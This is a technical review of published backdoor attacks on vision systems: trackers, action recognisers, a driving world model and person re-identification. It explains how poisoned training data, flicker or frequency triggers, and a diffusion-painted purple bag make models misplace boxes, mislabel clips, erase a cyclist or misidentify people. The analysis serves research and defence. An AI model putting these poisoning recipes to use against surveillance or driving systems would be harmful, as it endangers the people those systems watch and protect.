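Whether the error grows depends on whether the tracker still finds the object. Take an object 60 pixels wide that stands still. A tracker that always puts its box 6 pixels to the right of the object is never more than 6 pixels off, because it finds the object again in each new crop. A tracker that puts its box 6 pixels to the right of the previous box moves farther away every time. The same applies to a box that is 10% too wide. These numbers are an illustration, not measurements:

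| Triggered frames | Position error, relative to object | Position error, relative to previous box | Box width, 10% wider than object | Box width, 10% wider than previous box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 pixels | 6 pixels | 66 pixels | 66 pixels |
| 5 | 6 pixels | 30 pixels | 66 pixels | 97 pixels |
| 10 | 6 pixels | 60 pixels | 66 pixels | 156 pixels |
| 20 | 6 pixels | 120 pixels | 66 pixels | 404 pixels |

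The attacker could cause a steady sideways drift by always placing the trigger slightly to the right of the last box.

The path results suggest that errors build up. The backdoored SiamFC++ has a slope of 0.291. If its box stayed a fixed distance from the object, the box would move at the object's speed, and the slope would be close to the clean tracker's 0.059.

The size results suggest a more limited build-up. A single 10% increase in width and height gives a size ratio of 1.10, or 1.21 if the ratio compares areas, and the measured ratio of 1.78 is well above both. But if the width and height grew by 10% in every frame, the ratio would pass 1.78 within seven frames and keep rising. Something must limit the growth, possibly the smoothing that many Siamese trackers apply to changes in box size.

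Gu and colleagues vary the box's size, its path and the poisoning method in these tests, but not the share of frames that contain the trigger. Steering the box along a path presumably requires a trigger in most frames, since the tracker needs something to follow. Recovery after the trigger disappears probably depends on whether the object is still inside the search region, as it did for BadTrack and TAT.

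### Controlling size and path together

In the hybrid attack, the attacker changes the size of the box while holding it still or moving it. The table shows the average overlap between the predicted box and the one the attacker wanted, for SiamFC++ on GOT-10k. Higher overlap means a more successful attack.

| Training data | Shrink, hold still | Shrink and move | Enlarge, hold still | Enlarge and move |
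|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.294 | 0.190 | 0.390 | 0.313 |
| Random frames, dirty-label | 0.529 | 0.517 | 0.668 | 0.631 |
| Random frames, clean-label | 0.432 | 0.313 | 0.664 | 0.609 |
| Whole videos, dirty-label | 0.535 | 0.525 | 0.763 | 0.736 |
| Whole videos, clean-label | 0.558 | 0.538 | 0.755 | 0.718 |

With whole-video poisoning, adding movement weakens the attack only slightly. The overlap falls by at most 0.04, and the slope while moving is about 0.09, close to the slope at β = 0.1 when the attacker controls only the path.

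Shrinking the box gives lower overlaps than enlarging it, partly because the same position error reduces the overlap more for a smaller box. If a box is 10 pixels too far to one side, the overlap is 0.82 for a box 100 pixels wide but only 0.67 for one 50 pixels wide.

SiamRPN++ is again harder to attack. On OTB100, when the attacker shrinks and moves the box, whole-video poisoning gives an overlap of 0.289 with dirty labels and 0.235 with clean labels. Clean-label poisoning of random frames has almost no effect, with an overlap of 0.118 compared with 0.109 for the clean tracker.

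Gu and colleagues say that the backdoored trackers still perform well on clean videos. They also suggest a legitimate use for the method: watermarking datasets. An owner could plant a harmless backdoor in their data and later test whether someone else's tracker responds to the trigger. A response would suggest that the tracker was trained on that data.

### Optimised triggers on the object and the background

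Both trackers in these tests are Siamese. TSBA, an attack by Zhang and colleagues published in *Pattern Recognition* in March 2026, covers a wider range of trackers. It also needs only poisoned data, and it puts triggers on both the object and a selected part of the background. The clean-label versions of BadTrack and of the attack by Gu and colleagues each put triggers on only one of these.

Zhang and colleagues optimise the triggers with two losses to make them more effective and harder to notice. One is a contrastive loss, which TAT also uses. The other is a total variation loss, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

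$$L_{TV}(t)=\sum_{i,j}\big(|t_{i+1,j}-t_{i,j}|+|t_{i,j+1}-t_{i,j}|\big).$$

Here $t_{i,j}$ is the brightness of the trigger at row $i$ and column $j$. A row of four pixels that alternates between black and white, with values 0, 255, 0 and 255, contributes 765 to the loss, while a smooth change from black to white, with values 0, 85, 170 and 255, contributes 255. Lowering this loss therefore favours smooth patterns over sharp ones such as BadTrack's chequered square.

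Zhang and colleagues report that TSBA significantly degrades Siamese trackers, transformer trackers and trackers that use temporal information, and that it outperforms earlier attacks. They present it as a solution to a limitation of earlier poison-only attacks, which were untargeted, but degraded tracking alone doesn't show that the box goes where the attacker wants.

BadTrack had little effect on DiMP, but TSBA's success against temporal trackers suggests that using information from several frames doesn't by itself protect a tracker from poisoned data.

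It is less clear how far this applies to trackers that keep learning, such as DiMP. A tracker that uses "temporal information" can either replace a stored template occasionally or repeatedly update its model of the object. These designs could respond differently to a trigger, so an attack's success against the first kind would be weak evidence that it also works on DiMP.

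## Triggers spread over time in video action recognition

An action recogniser labels a whole clip. Unlike a tracker, it has no bounding box that can carry an error from one frame to the next, so an attacker mainly has to get enough of the trigger into the frames the network receives. Researchers have put triggers in every frame, in a single frame, and in changes between frames that can't be seen in any one frame. Many of these attacks succeed more than 95% of the time.

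Success rates for action recognisers count the triggered videos that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

### How sampling can remove a trigger

An action recogniser usually processes only a fixed number of frames from a video, often 32, each cropped to a square. At test time it usually repeats this several times with different starting points and crops, then averages the predictions. Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Look, Listen, and Attack*, point out that this sampling and cropping can remove a trigger, since the software may skip the only triggered frame or crop out a patch in the corner.

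If the software makes a 32-frame clip from a ten-second, 300-frame video by starting at a random point and taking every second frame, a frame in the middle of the video has about a 13% chance of being included.

Averaging scores across clips weakens a trigger that appears in only a few of them. Suppose the software averages the scores from five clips. For a clip without the trigger, the network gives the correct label a score of 0.80 and the attacker's label 0.01. For a clip with the trigger, the scores are 0.03 and 0.95. If only one clip contains the trigger, the averages are about 0.65 and 0.20, so the software still chooses the correct label.

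| Clips with the trigger | Average score, correct label | Average score, attacker's label | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.65 | 0.20 | Correct |
| 2 of 5 | 0.49 | 0.39 | Correct |
| 3 of 5 | 0.34 | 0.57 | Attacker's |

Cropping can be just as damaging. If the software keeps only the central 224 pixels of a 340-pixel-wide frame, it removes 58 pixels from each side, including all of a 21-pixel patch in the corner.

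Hammoud and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the pipeline can avoid all this by submitting a video of exactly 32 frames, already cropped to the right size. A system could prevent this by requiring longer videos. The method also doesn't work against a surveillance camera, because the attacker doesn't supply the file.

### A patch in every frame, with correct labels

In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020) put a visible patch in every frame of some training videos from the target class and left the labels correct. Correct labels make the backdoor hard to plant, because the network can learn the class from the action and ignore the patch. When the patch was a fixed or random pattern, the attack succeeded on only 0 to 4% of videos.

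The attacker optimises the trigger patch before poisoning the data. They use a normally trained network to adjust the patch's pixels until the patch pushes videos of many different actions towards the target class. The resulting pattern differs from frame to frame. With this patch, the attack succeeds on 82.2% of videos.

Some of that success may come from ordinary weaknesses in the victim's network rather than from the backdoor, because the patch already fools the network on which it was optimised. *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also describes the method as impractical because the attacker needs access to the clean training set.

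Although the patch appeared in every frame, the success rate fell to 56.3% with random frame sampling and cropping. Cropping can remove part of the patch, and skipping frames breaks up its sequence of patterns, but the figure doesn't separate the two effects.

Zhao and colleagues also attacked a network that receives optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames, instead of the frames themselves. The attack's success rate was 15.2% against this network alone and 54.7% when they combined this network with one that receives ordinary frames.

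### A fixed trigger or one that changes

Hammoud and colleagues dispute the conclusion that image backdoors work poorly on video. In their experiments the attacker controls the training, puts a trigger in 10% of the videos and changes their labels to the target class. They test five triggers from research on images:

- BadNet adds a small patch.
- Blend mixes a faint picture into the frame.
- SIG adds a striped wave pattern.
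- WaNet slightly warps the frame.
- FTrojan changes a few of the frame's spatial frequencies.

Each trigger has a static version, which is identical in every frame, and a dynamic version, which varies between frames. For example, the patch may move or the warp may change. In both versions, all 32 frames contain a trigger.

The table gives success rates for I3D, a convolutional network whose filters extend through time as well as across the picture. UCF-101 and HMDB-51 are collections of short videos showing 101 and 51 kinds of action. Kinetics-Sounds contains videos of actions that people can recognise by sound.

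| Trigger | UCF-101, static | UCF-101, dynamic | HMDB-51, static | HMDB-51, dynamic | Kinetics-Sounds, static | Kinetics-Sounds, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| Blend | 99.3 | 99.4 | 86.7 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 95.8 |
| SIG | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| WaNet | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| FTrojan | 99.3 | 99.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 | 97.9 | 95.3 |

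Nearly every trigger works, whether it is static or changes over time. Most static and dynamic versions differ by less than one percentage point. The largest difference is for Blend on HMDB-51, but there the attacker also replaces the blended picture with random noise, so the change over time may not explain the gain.

The backdoored networks also perform well on clean videos, with accuracy at most 2.6 points below that of a normal I3D. Hammoud and colleagues say that dynamic triggers almost always improve clean accuracy too, but in their results, clean accuracy is lower with the dynamic version in eight of the fifteen comparisons.

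The labels are probably a large part of the reason a simple patch fails in one study and succeeds in the other. When poisoned videos have false labels, the network can't predict those labels by recognising the action, so it has to learn the trigger.

### How many frames need the trigger

Hammoud and colleagues then varied how many of the 32 frames contained the trigger. They trained networks on UCF-101 with 1, 8, 16, 32 or a random number of triggered frames per clip, and tested each network with 1, 8, 16 and 32. Training with one triggered frame gave the best results overall. They published the results only as a chart.

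A network trained on clips with 32 triggered frames can learn to rely on the trigger appearing throughout the clip, whereas one trained with a single triggered frame per clip has to react to a single appearance. An attacker targeting the second network can show the trigger briefly, provided the software samples that frame in enough clips to change the average across them.

The test counts frames that reach the network, so one triggered frame out of 32 doesn't mean that one frame in a long recording is enough. A patch in view for a second is much more likely to appear in several clips than one in view for a thirtieth of a second.

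### Lag, blur and compression faults

An attacker can also use naturally occurring video faults as triggers. Hammoud and colleagues tried frame lag, motion blur and the corrupted blocks caused by video compression errors. The lag was two frames on UCF-101 and three on the other datasets.

| Trigger | UCF-101, I3D | HMDB-51, I3D | Kinetics-Sounds, I3D | UCF-101, SlowFast | UCF-101, TSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
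| Frame lag | 97.2 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Compression fault | 99.9 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 99.0 |
| Motion blur | 99.9 | 97.5 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.4 |

SlowFast, like I3D, uses filters that extend through time. TSM processes frames with a network built for single images but exchanges some features between neighbouring frames. This limited exchange seems to be enough for TSM to learn a backdoor based on lag.

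Blur and compression faults are visible in individual frames, but lag affects when frames appear. Each frame can still look normal, so someone who inspected the training videos one frame at a time would find nothing wrong.

Natural triggers also have a drawback for the attacker, because a slow connection or a moving camera could set off the backdoor by accident. An operator might notice that laggy videos keep getting the same label, though standard test videos may contain too few such faults to reveal the problem.

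### Triggers in the sound

Some action recognisers use sound as well as pictures. Hammoud and colleagues planted backdoors in an audio network with two quiet triggers, an 800 Hz tone and a band of noise between 5 and 6 kHz. The tone succeeded on 96.4% of Kinetics-Sounds clips and the noise on 96.0%. The network was a weak recogniser even before poisoning, with an accuracy of 49.2%, which fell to about 47% afterwards.

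They then combined the backdoored audio and video networks in two ways. In late fusion, each network makes its own prediction and the software combines the scores. In early fusion, a new classifier learns from the features of both networks together.

| Where the trigger is | Success with late fusion (%) | Success with early fusion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 63.4–75.1 | 98.2–99.8 |
| Sound only | 71.0–77.9 | 92.2–93.7 |
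| Both | 99.3–100 | 99.8–100 |

Late fusion resembles averaging over clips, because predictions from a clean soundtrack can outweigh those from triggered frames. Combining ordinary frames with optical flow also weakened the attack by Zhao and colleagues. With early fusion, the new classifier can learn to rely on the triggered features regardless of what the other network detects.

### A flicker that no single frame shows

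*A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) describes a trigger that depends entirely on how colour changes over time. The attack targets a network in a face-login system rather than an action recogniser. The network checks whether the camera is filming a living person or a recording of one, and the backdoor makes it accept recordings.

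The trigger is a flicker in the blue part of the picture. In frame $j$, the attacker multiplies all blue values by

$$(1-\Delta)+\Delta\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(j-1)}{T}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the strength of the flicker and $T$ is the number of frames in one cycle. Guo and colleagues use $\Delta=0.07$ and $T=2$ in training, so the multiplier alternates between 1 and 0.86. Here is what happens over eight frames to a scene with a blue value of 100:

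| Version | Blue value in each frame | Odd frames minus even frames |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 |
| Trigger | 100, 86, 100, 86, 100, 86, 100, 86 | 56 |
| Same frames, reordered | 100, 100, 100, 100, 86, 86, 86, 86 | 0 |

A frame with a blue value of 86 looks slightly yellower than the others, but a lamp or camera setting could cause the same tint. Only the alternation distinguishes the triggered clip. A network could detect this pattern by adding up the blue values in the odd frames and subtracting those in the even ones, as in the last column. Reordering the frames can remove this signal even though every triggered frame remains.

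Skipping frames can also remove this trigger. If the software keeps only frames 1, 3, 5 and 7, all the blue values are 100. Frame sampling therefore disturbs this trigger more easily than it disturbs a patch in the corner. Cropping, which can remove such a patch, doesn't affect this trigger because the multiplier is the same everywhere in the frame.

Guo and colleagues face the same difficulty as Zhao and colleagues because the labels stay correct. When they poisoned a random 30% of the videos of living people, the attack succeeded on less than 5% of recordings. It worked much better when they chose the videos that were hardest for another network to classify, because the flicker was then more useful to the victim's network. With a stronger flicker at test time ($\Delta=0.3$), the success rate rose to 79.2%. Adding faint noise to hide the ordinary signs of a living person raised it to 99.4%.

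The strong flicker is no longer subtle, because it lowers a blue value of 100 to 40 in every other frame. At the faint strength used in training, the same two attacks succeeded on 52.4% and 63.4% of recordings.

These results are for a network that reads 50 consecutive frames in order. On an I3D-type network, the best version reached about 99% with a much weaker flicker ($\Delta=0.1$).

### Building a trigger from waves in time and space

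Li, Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one that developed FSBA, also spread their trigger over time, but they combine thousands of faint waves that vary both over time and across the picture. They chose this design partly to evade defences that examine frames one at a time.

The attacker builds the trigger in three steps:

1. A Fourier transform rewrites the clip as a sum of waves. Each wave has its own rhythm along the time axis and its own pattern of stripes across the picture.
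2. The attacker adds a fixed amount, $\delta$, to selected waves. The main experiments use ten frequencies along the time axis, each with 625 combinations of frequencies across the picture.
3. The inverse transform turns the result back into a video, and the attacker clips any pixel values outside the range from 0 to 255.

If $b_n$ are the waves, $r_n$ their original strengths, $\mathcal{I}$ the selected set and $\Pi$ the final correction of pixel values, the triggered video is

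$$\tilde v=\Pi\left(\sum_n r_n b_n+\delta\sum_{n\in\mathcal{I}}b_n\right).$$

The first sum is the original video. The second sum doesn't depend on the video, so apart from the final correction, the attacker adds the same faint moving pattern to every clip.

In the experiments $\delta$ is 50,000, but the usual inverse transform divides it by the number of pixels in the clip, about 1.6 million for 32 frames of 224 by 224 pixels. Each selected wave therefore changes a pixel by about 0.03 brightness levels. The published image-quality score implies that all the waves together typically change a pixel by about two levels out of 255.

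Li, Wang and colleagues number the ten time frequencies 35 to 44, but a 32-frame clip has only 32 time frequencies, numbered 0 to 31, so the trigger's exact frequencies are unclear.

The paper argues that only the combination of faint patterns in consecutive frames can trigger the backdoor. No frame contains the whole trigger, but each may contain part of it, and the network might learn to recognise one of those parts on its own. The paper doesn't report a test with a single triggered frame or with the frames reordered, so it isn't certain that the network relies on the sequence.

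### Results of the temporally distributed attack

Li, Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter the training data but doesn't know the network's design. The attacker adds the trigger to 20% of the videos and changes their labels to the target class. The researchers test the attack on UCF-101, HMDB-51 and videos of 50 signs from Greek Sign Language (GSL).

Each cell in the table gives the success rate, followed in brackets by accuracy on clean videos for a normal and a backdoored network.

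| Network | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | GSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 97.9 (84.5, 81.0) | 97.6 (60.6, 59.8) | 99.9 (95.3, 89.6) |
| Res(2+1)D | 99.4 (77.4, 69.9) | 99.6 (53.6, 53.0) | 100.0 (95.6, 91.1) |
| S3D | 96.9 (90.6, 90.3) | 90.4 (69.3, 67.5) | 100.0 (95.4, 93.8) |
| I3D | 97.3 (89.0, 87.5) | 85.0 (66.6, 59.0) | 99.5 (94.2, 92.2) |

All four are convolutional networks that combine information across frames. The attack also succeeded on 97.8% of UCF-101 videos with TimeSformer, a transformer that received only eight frames per video.

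Poisoning only 5% of the training videos still gave an attack success rate above 90% on UCF-101 for SlowFast and Res(2+1)D. With 1% poisoned, the rate was around 80% for Res(2+1)D, but the other networks hardly learned the backdoor.

A trigger spread over time is harder to see than an ordinary patch, but it isn't more effective. In the same tests on SlowFast, a white square in every frame succeeded on 98.6% of UCF-101 videos, compared with 97.9% for the distributed trigger.

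The trigger may not need to span the whole clip. Li, Wang and colleagues also built a version from wavelets, each covering only two neighbouring frames. By their published definition, the selected wavelets lie within ten of the 32 frames. This version succeeded on 97.3% to 99.9% of videos across the four convolutional networks on UCF-101 and HMDB-51. On I3D with HMDB-51, it reached 99.4%, compared with 85.0% for the Fourier version.

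### Missing frames and other rhythms

In the main experiments, the attacker adds the trigger after the software has reduced each video to 32 frames, so sampling can't damage it. To test an attacker who doesn't know how the software will sample the video, Li, Wang and colleagues added the trigger to 32 frames and then kept only 16. The attack on S3D still succeeded 96.4% of the time on UCF-101, compared with 96.9% in the main test.

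This shows that the attack can still work when half the frames are removed, but the network was apparently trained on videos shortened in the same way, so it could learn whatever remained of the trigger in the 16 frames. A harder test would be to train the network with one sampling pattern and deploy it with another, or to drop frames at random.

Another experiment suggests that the backdoor depends less on an exact frequency than its design implies. Li, Wang and colleagues left the backdoored networks unchanged and moved the trigger to other temporal frequencies. Lower frequencies also set off the backdoor in all four networks. The trigger became less effective as the frequency rose, but the attack's success rate dropped quickly on SlowFast and stayed high on Res(2+1)D.

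They attribute this to the final correction of pixel values, which slightly alters every frequency in the training videos. The network may have learned these side effects of the attacker's processing along with the intended trigger. If so, a faint pattern with a different rhythm could set off the backdoor by accident.

### Motion and timing in newer video models

Recent attacks use movement as part of the trigger. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks a driving model that receives four video frames and predicts the next four. The trigger is an oncoming delivery rider in yellow who moves and grows larger from frame to frame. The attacker inserts the rider into the first four frames of some training clips but leaves the next four unchanged, so the model learns to predict frames without the rider.

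With 5% of the training clips poisoned, the model erased the rider from all four predicted frames in 92.5% of cases when the rider was visible in all four input frames, compared with 18.8% for an unpoisoned model. The backdoored model's rate fell to 78.4% when the test also included clips where the rider appeared in only some of the input frames. The attack therefore works better when the rider is visible throughout, but doesn't require it. Shuai and colleagues show examples of clips where the rider appears in exactly two frames, but give no success rate for them.

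The error also affected path planning. A separate module, trained only on clean data, plans the car's path from the driving model's internal features. In 86.2% of cases, the driving model erased the rider and the planner produced an unsafe path, so about 93% of the erasures led to an unsafe plan. The tests measured only the planned paths, and the car didn't drive them.

*BadAction* (2026) describes a backdoor in models that generate video in response to a user's movements, as a video game does. The trigger is a short, fixed sequence of these movements, not something in the picture. The model has learned to produce a still picture from that point on, so the attacker needs the trigger only once.

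Video-language models, which answer questions about a video, also sample frames and pool their features. *VidDoS* (2026) describes how this dilutes faint noise spread across the picture, so its attack puts the same patch in every frame. *VidDoS* is an adversarial attack on a normally trained model, but the same dilution could weaken a faint backdoor trigger.

### A clip label is not a track

None of these results show that a trigger would work on a tracker, because a tracker outputs an object's position in each frame rather than a label for the whole clip. Researchers would have to test the attacks on trackers to find out.

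A tracker such as SiamFC compares one search region at a time with a fixed template. It never processes a sequence of frames together, so it has no direct way to detect a trigger spread over time, such as an alternating flicker or a two-frame lag. Trackers that store several templates or keep learning during the video might detect some of these triggers, but they use earlier frames very differently from an action recognition model that processes a 32-frame clip together.

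The consequences of success differ too. A wrong label ends with its clip, whereas a misplaced box also changes where the tracker searches next.

A patch in every frame can still have little effect when the model has to follow a particular object. Hammoud and colleagues' static BadNet patch worked on 99.6% of UCF-101 videos. In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, the same kind of patch made SAM2 lose an object marked with a point in only 3.5% of frames, compared with 2.1% for an unpoisoned SAM2. The poisoned model's attention stayed on the object the user had marked. The two studies used different patches and poisoning rates, but the difference in results is large.

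Even the success of the attack designed specifically for SAM2 depended on how the user marked the object. Its best success rate on the DAVIS videos fell from about 95% with a point to 66.1% with the object's full outline in the first frame.

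## Backdoors in person and vehicle re-identification

A re-identification (re-ID) model helps a camera system decide whether two pictures show the same person or vehicle. It outputs an embedding rather than a box or a label, so an attacker who plants a backdoor has to control the embedding.

Two published attacks plant backdoors in person re-identification models. One adds an invisible code to a picture to make the model mistake the person for someone the attacker chooses, and succeeds about 92% of the time. The other uses a purple shoulder bag as the trigger. When volunteers carried a real bag, the attack succeeded on 69% to 94% of pictures, depending on the model. These success rates are measured on single pictures, not tracks.

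### From a picture to a ranked list

A re-ID system keeps a gallery of pictures of people it has already seen. When a camera films someone, the system searches the gallery in four steps:

1. A detector crops the person out of the frame. This crop is the query.
2. The re-ID network turns the query into an embedding, which may contain around two thousand numbers.
3. The software computes the distance between this embedding and the embedding of every gallery picture.
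4. It ranks the gallery from nearest to farthest. An operator can look through the top of the list, or the software can accept the nearest picture if its distance is below a threshold.

Researchers often report rank-10 accuracy, the share of queries for which the right person appears among the ten nearest pictures.

One common way to train such a network uses three pictures at a time: an anchor $a$, another picture $p$ of the same person, and a picture $n$ of someone else. The triplet loss is

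$$L=\max\big(0,\;d(a,p)-d(a,n)+m\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between embeddings and $m$ is a safety margin. If the same person is 0.5 away, the other person 0.6 away and the margin 0.3, the loss is 0.2, and training pushes the two people further apart.

Re-identification systems are used on people who were not in the training set, so the network has to learn what distinguishes people in general. This task is known as open-set recognition. Market-1501, a standard dataset of 36,036 pictures, has 751 people for training and 750 others for testing.

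To copy BadNets, an attacker can add a trigger to some training pictures and relabel them as person 12, but person 12 is a stranger photographed for the dataset. If the attacker wants an airport's cameras to mistake them for a particular employee, there is no training label for that employee.

### Evasion and impersonation

In an evasion attack, the model fails to match a person carrying the trigger with earlier pictures of them. In an impersonation attack, it matches that person with someone the attacker has chosen.

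Suppose an embedding has only two numbers and the gallery holds one picture each of Anna at (1, 1), Ben at (5, 1) and Carla at (3, 5). The software accepts a match if the distance is below 1. Anna walks past a camera:

| Anna's new picture | Embedding | Distance to Anna | Distance to Ben | Distance to Carla | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | (1.3, 1.4) | 0.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | Anna |
| Evasion trigger | (1, 5) | 4.0 | 5.7 | 2.0 | No match |
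| Impersonation trigger | (4.7, 1.4) | 3.7 | 0.5 | 4.0 | Ben |

A ranked list without a threshold always has someone at the top, and in the evasion case that is Carla. Evasion then means that the right person is missing from the top of the list. With a list of ten, impersonation doesn't guarantee evasion, because the list can include both Anna and Ben.

### Hiding a stranger's identity in a picture

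Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2023) distinguish three attack settings in *Invisible Backdoor Attack With Dynamic Triggers Against Person Re-Identification*. In an all-to-one attack, every triggered image gets the same target label. In an all-to-all attack, the target can be any class in the training set. In their own setting, all-to-unknown, the target can be someone who isn't in the training set.

A fixed pattern can't specify such a person, so their attack, DT-IBA, makes a new trigger for each target. The attacker needs a reference picture of the target and proceeds as follows:

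1. An identity hashing network extracts features from the reference picture. The attacker trains it separately from the victim's model, partly with the triplet loss.
2. A pooling step reduces each grid of features to one number, $g_c=\left(\frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x\in X_c} x^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}$, where $X_c$ is the grid and $\alpha$ controls how much the largest values count. For the values 1, 1, 1 and 5, the result is the plain average of 2 if $\alpha=1$, and about 3.2 if $\alpha=3$.
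3. A final layer compresses these numbers into a code of 128 bits.
4. A second network, based on a method for hiding messages in photographs, spreads the code over the attacker's picture as tiny changes to the pixels. During training, one set of losses keeps the altered picture close to the original, and another makes sure that a decoder can recover the code.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker pairs up people in the training set, hides a code describing one person in pictures of the other, and relabels those pictures as the first person. The victim's model can thus learn the general rule that a picture shows whoever its hidden code describes. At test time, the attacker computes codes for people the model has never seen.

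This is large-scale dirty-label poisoning, with about 37.5% of the training pictures poisoned in the main tests. Spreading the false labels over many people makes them less conspicuous. In a dataset of 750 people with 20 pictures each, poisoning 38% of the pictures would give a single target 5,700 extra pictures, but would give each of 375 targets only about 15.

The table shows how often the target appeared among the ten nearest gallery pictures on Market-1501.

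| What the attacker hides in the picture | Training pictures poisoned | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 128-bit identity code | 38.8% | 91.9 |
| 128-bit identity code | 75% | 96.9 |
| Uncompressed features, added straight to the pixels | 38.8% | 12.7 |
| Random noise in place of the code | 38.8% | 0.8 |

Pictures of ten random people would include a given one of the 750 test subjects about 1.3% of the time, so random noise does no better than chance. The model evidently responds to the content of the code. 64-bit codes worked less well because they held too little information, and codes longer than 128 bits damaged the picture.

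Clean pictures gave little sign of the backdoor, since rank-10 accuracy on them stayed at 96.7% or higher at every poisoning rate. For evasion, Sun and colleagues compared DT-IBA with BadNets and four other image backdoors on the FastReID model. DT-IBA was the most effective, with the right person appearing in the top ten for only 1.07% of triggered queries. They also report high success rates on DukeMTMC-reID, which has 702 people for training and 702 others for testing.

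### Does the target's own picture need a trigger?

The formal definition of DT-IBA casts some doubt on how freely an attacker could impersonate people. Let $T(x,\hat y)$ be picture $x$ with the code of target $\hat y$ hidden in it, $x_i$ the query, and $x_t$ a gallery picture. With $K=10$, the attack should achieve

$$\mathrm{Rank}\big(T(x_i,\hat y),\,x_t\big)>K \quad\text{if } x_i \text{ and } x_t \text{ show the same person,}$$

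$$\mathrm{Rank}\big(T(x_i,\hat y),\,T(x_t,\hat y)\big)\le K \quad\text{if they show different people.}$$

The first line describes evasion and the second describes impersonation, where the gallery picture also contains the trigger. If the attack needs this, the attacker has to tamper with the system's stored pictures as well as their own, much as TAT needs a trigger in both of a tracker's crops. The published scoring procedure only checks whether a gallery picture of the target appears in the top ten, and doesn't specify whether that picture carries a trigger. Evasion doesn't require tampering with the gallery, since the first line leaves it clean.

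The hashing step is also puzzling because Sun and colleagues name MD5 as their hash function, and MD5 gives unrelated codes for inputs that differ even slightly. Two photographs of the same target would produce unrelated codes, making the triplet loss pointless. The attack makes more sense if the trained network itself produces the code.

Voice recognition researchers face the same open-set problem and have tried a simpler solution. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) distinguishes the target, a speaker in the training set whose label the attacker uses, from the victim, an enrolled speaker the attacker wants to impersonate later. The attacker uses a clean model to find a target whose embedding is close to the victim's, then plants an ordinary backdoor for that target. A recording with the trigger should then have an embedding close enough to the victim's for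 the system to accept it. A similar approach might work for re-ID, but only if someone in the training set looks enough like the person the attacker wants to impersonate.

### A trigger to wear

DT-IBA's trigger alters the pixels of an image after the camera captures it. Someone walking past a surveillance camera can't apply it without access to the system between the camera and the re-ID model. A team with some of the same members therefore looked for a trigger that an attacker could carry.

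An attacker can plant a backdoor triggered by a physical object by photographing hundreds of people with the object and adding the pictures to a training dataset, but this is slow and expensive. *DiffPhysBA* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead adds a purple shoulder bag to existing training pictures with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. The attacker later wears a real bag to trigger the backdoor.

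The painting works like this:

1. Pose-estimation software finds the person's joints and marks the area from shoulder to wrist, where a bag would hang.
2. The diffusion model receives the picture, the marked area, a photograph of the bag and a caption such as "a purple bag", and starts to fill in the area.
3. During the denoising, an existing re-ID model examines a preview of the finished picture and checks that it still shows the right person, both as a whole and in horizontal strips.
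4. The software corrects the next step accordingly.

The correction in step 4 is

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon+s(t)\,\nabla_{z_t}L_{\mathrm{ReID}},$$

where $z_t$ is the unfinished image at step $t$, $\epsilon$ the noise that the diffusion model wants to remove, $L_{\mathrm{ReID}}$ the re-ID model's error on the preview, and $s(t)$ the strength of the correction. None of the networks needs retraining.

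Without this guidance, an off-the-shelf diffusion model handles small, blurry surveillance crops badly, and the bag looks pasted on. The guidance also makes the attack more effective. For the re-ID model PCB, a real bag worked as a trigger 43.8% of the time after training on crudely pasted bags, 57.9% after training on bags painted without guidance, and 69.4% with the full method.

### Painted bags and real ones

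Sun and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training pictures in Market-1501 and in the larger MSMT17, then tested six re-ID models. For the physical test, they took 2,478 pictures of 141 volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without a purple bag. An attack succeeds if the target appears in the top ten.

| Training data | Model | Success, painted bag (%) | Success, real bag (%) | Right person in top ten, normal model, real bag (%) | Right person in top ten, backdoored model, real bag (%) |
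|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | Swin | 96.4 | 94.4 | 61.2 | 7.5 |
| Market-1501 | ConvNeXt | 96.8 | 91.8 | 53.0 | 11.2 |
| Market-1501 | AGW | 95.7 | 82.3 | 15.3 | 6.4 |
| Market-1501 | BoT | 96.5 | 84.1 | 19.0 | 7.0 |
| Market-1501 | PCB | 95.8 | 69.4 | 52.4 | 14.2 |
| Market-1501 | HRNet-18 | 96.4 | 82.5 | 53.4 | 16.6 |
| MSMT17 | Swin | 88.6 | 85.6 | 49.8 | 24.7 |
| MSMT17 | ConvNeXt | 88.5 | 84.9 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
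| MSMT17 | AGW | 94.1 | 89.2 | 46.6 | 21.0 |
| MSMT17 | BoT | 94.1 | 69.4 | 46.6 | 43.6 |
| MSMT17 | PCB | 87.2 | 82.3 | 50.2 | 14.9 |
| MSMT17 | HRNet-18 | 89.1 | 81.7 | 56.0 | 13.1 |

With a real bag, only two of the twelve models exceed a 90% success rate, although the abstract reports that level for both the digital and the physical tests. Still, a backdoor planted entirely with painted bags responds to a real one most of the time. The physical tests of FSBA and TAT did not establish as much, because they were reported without scores.

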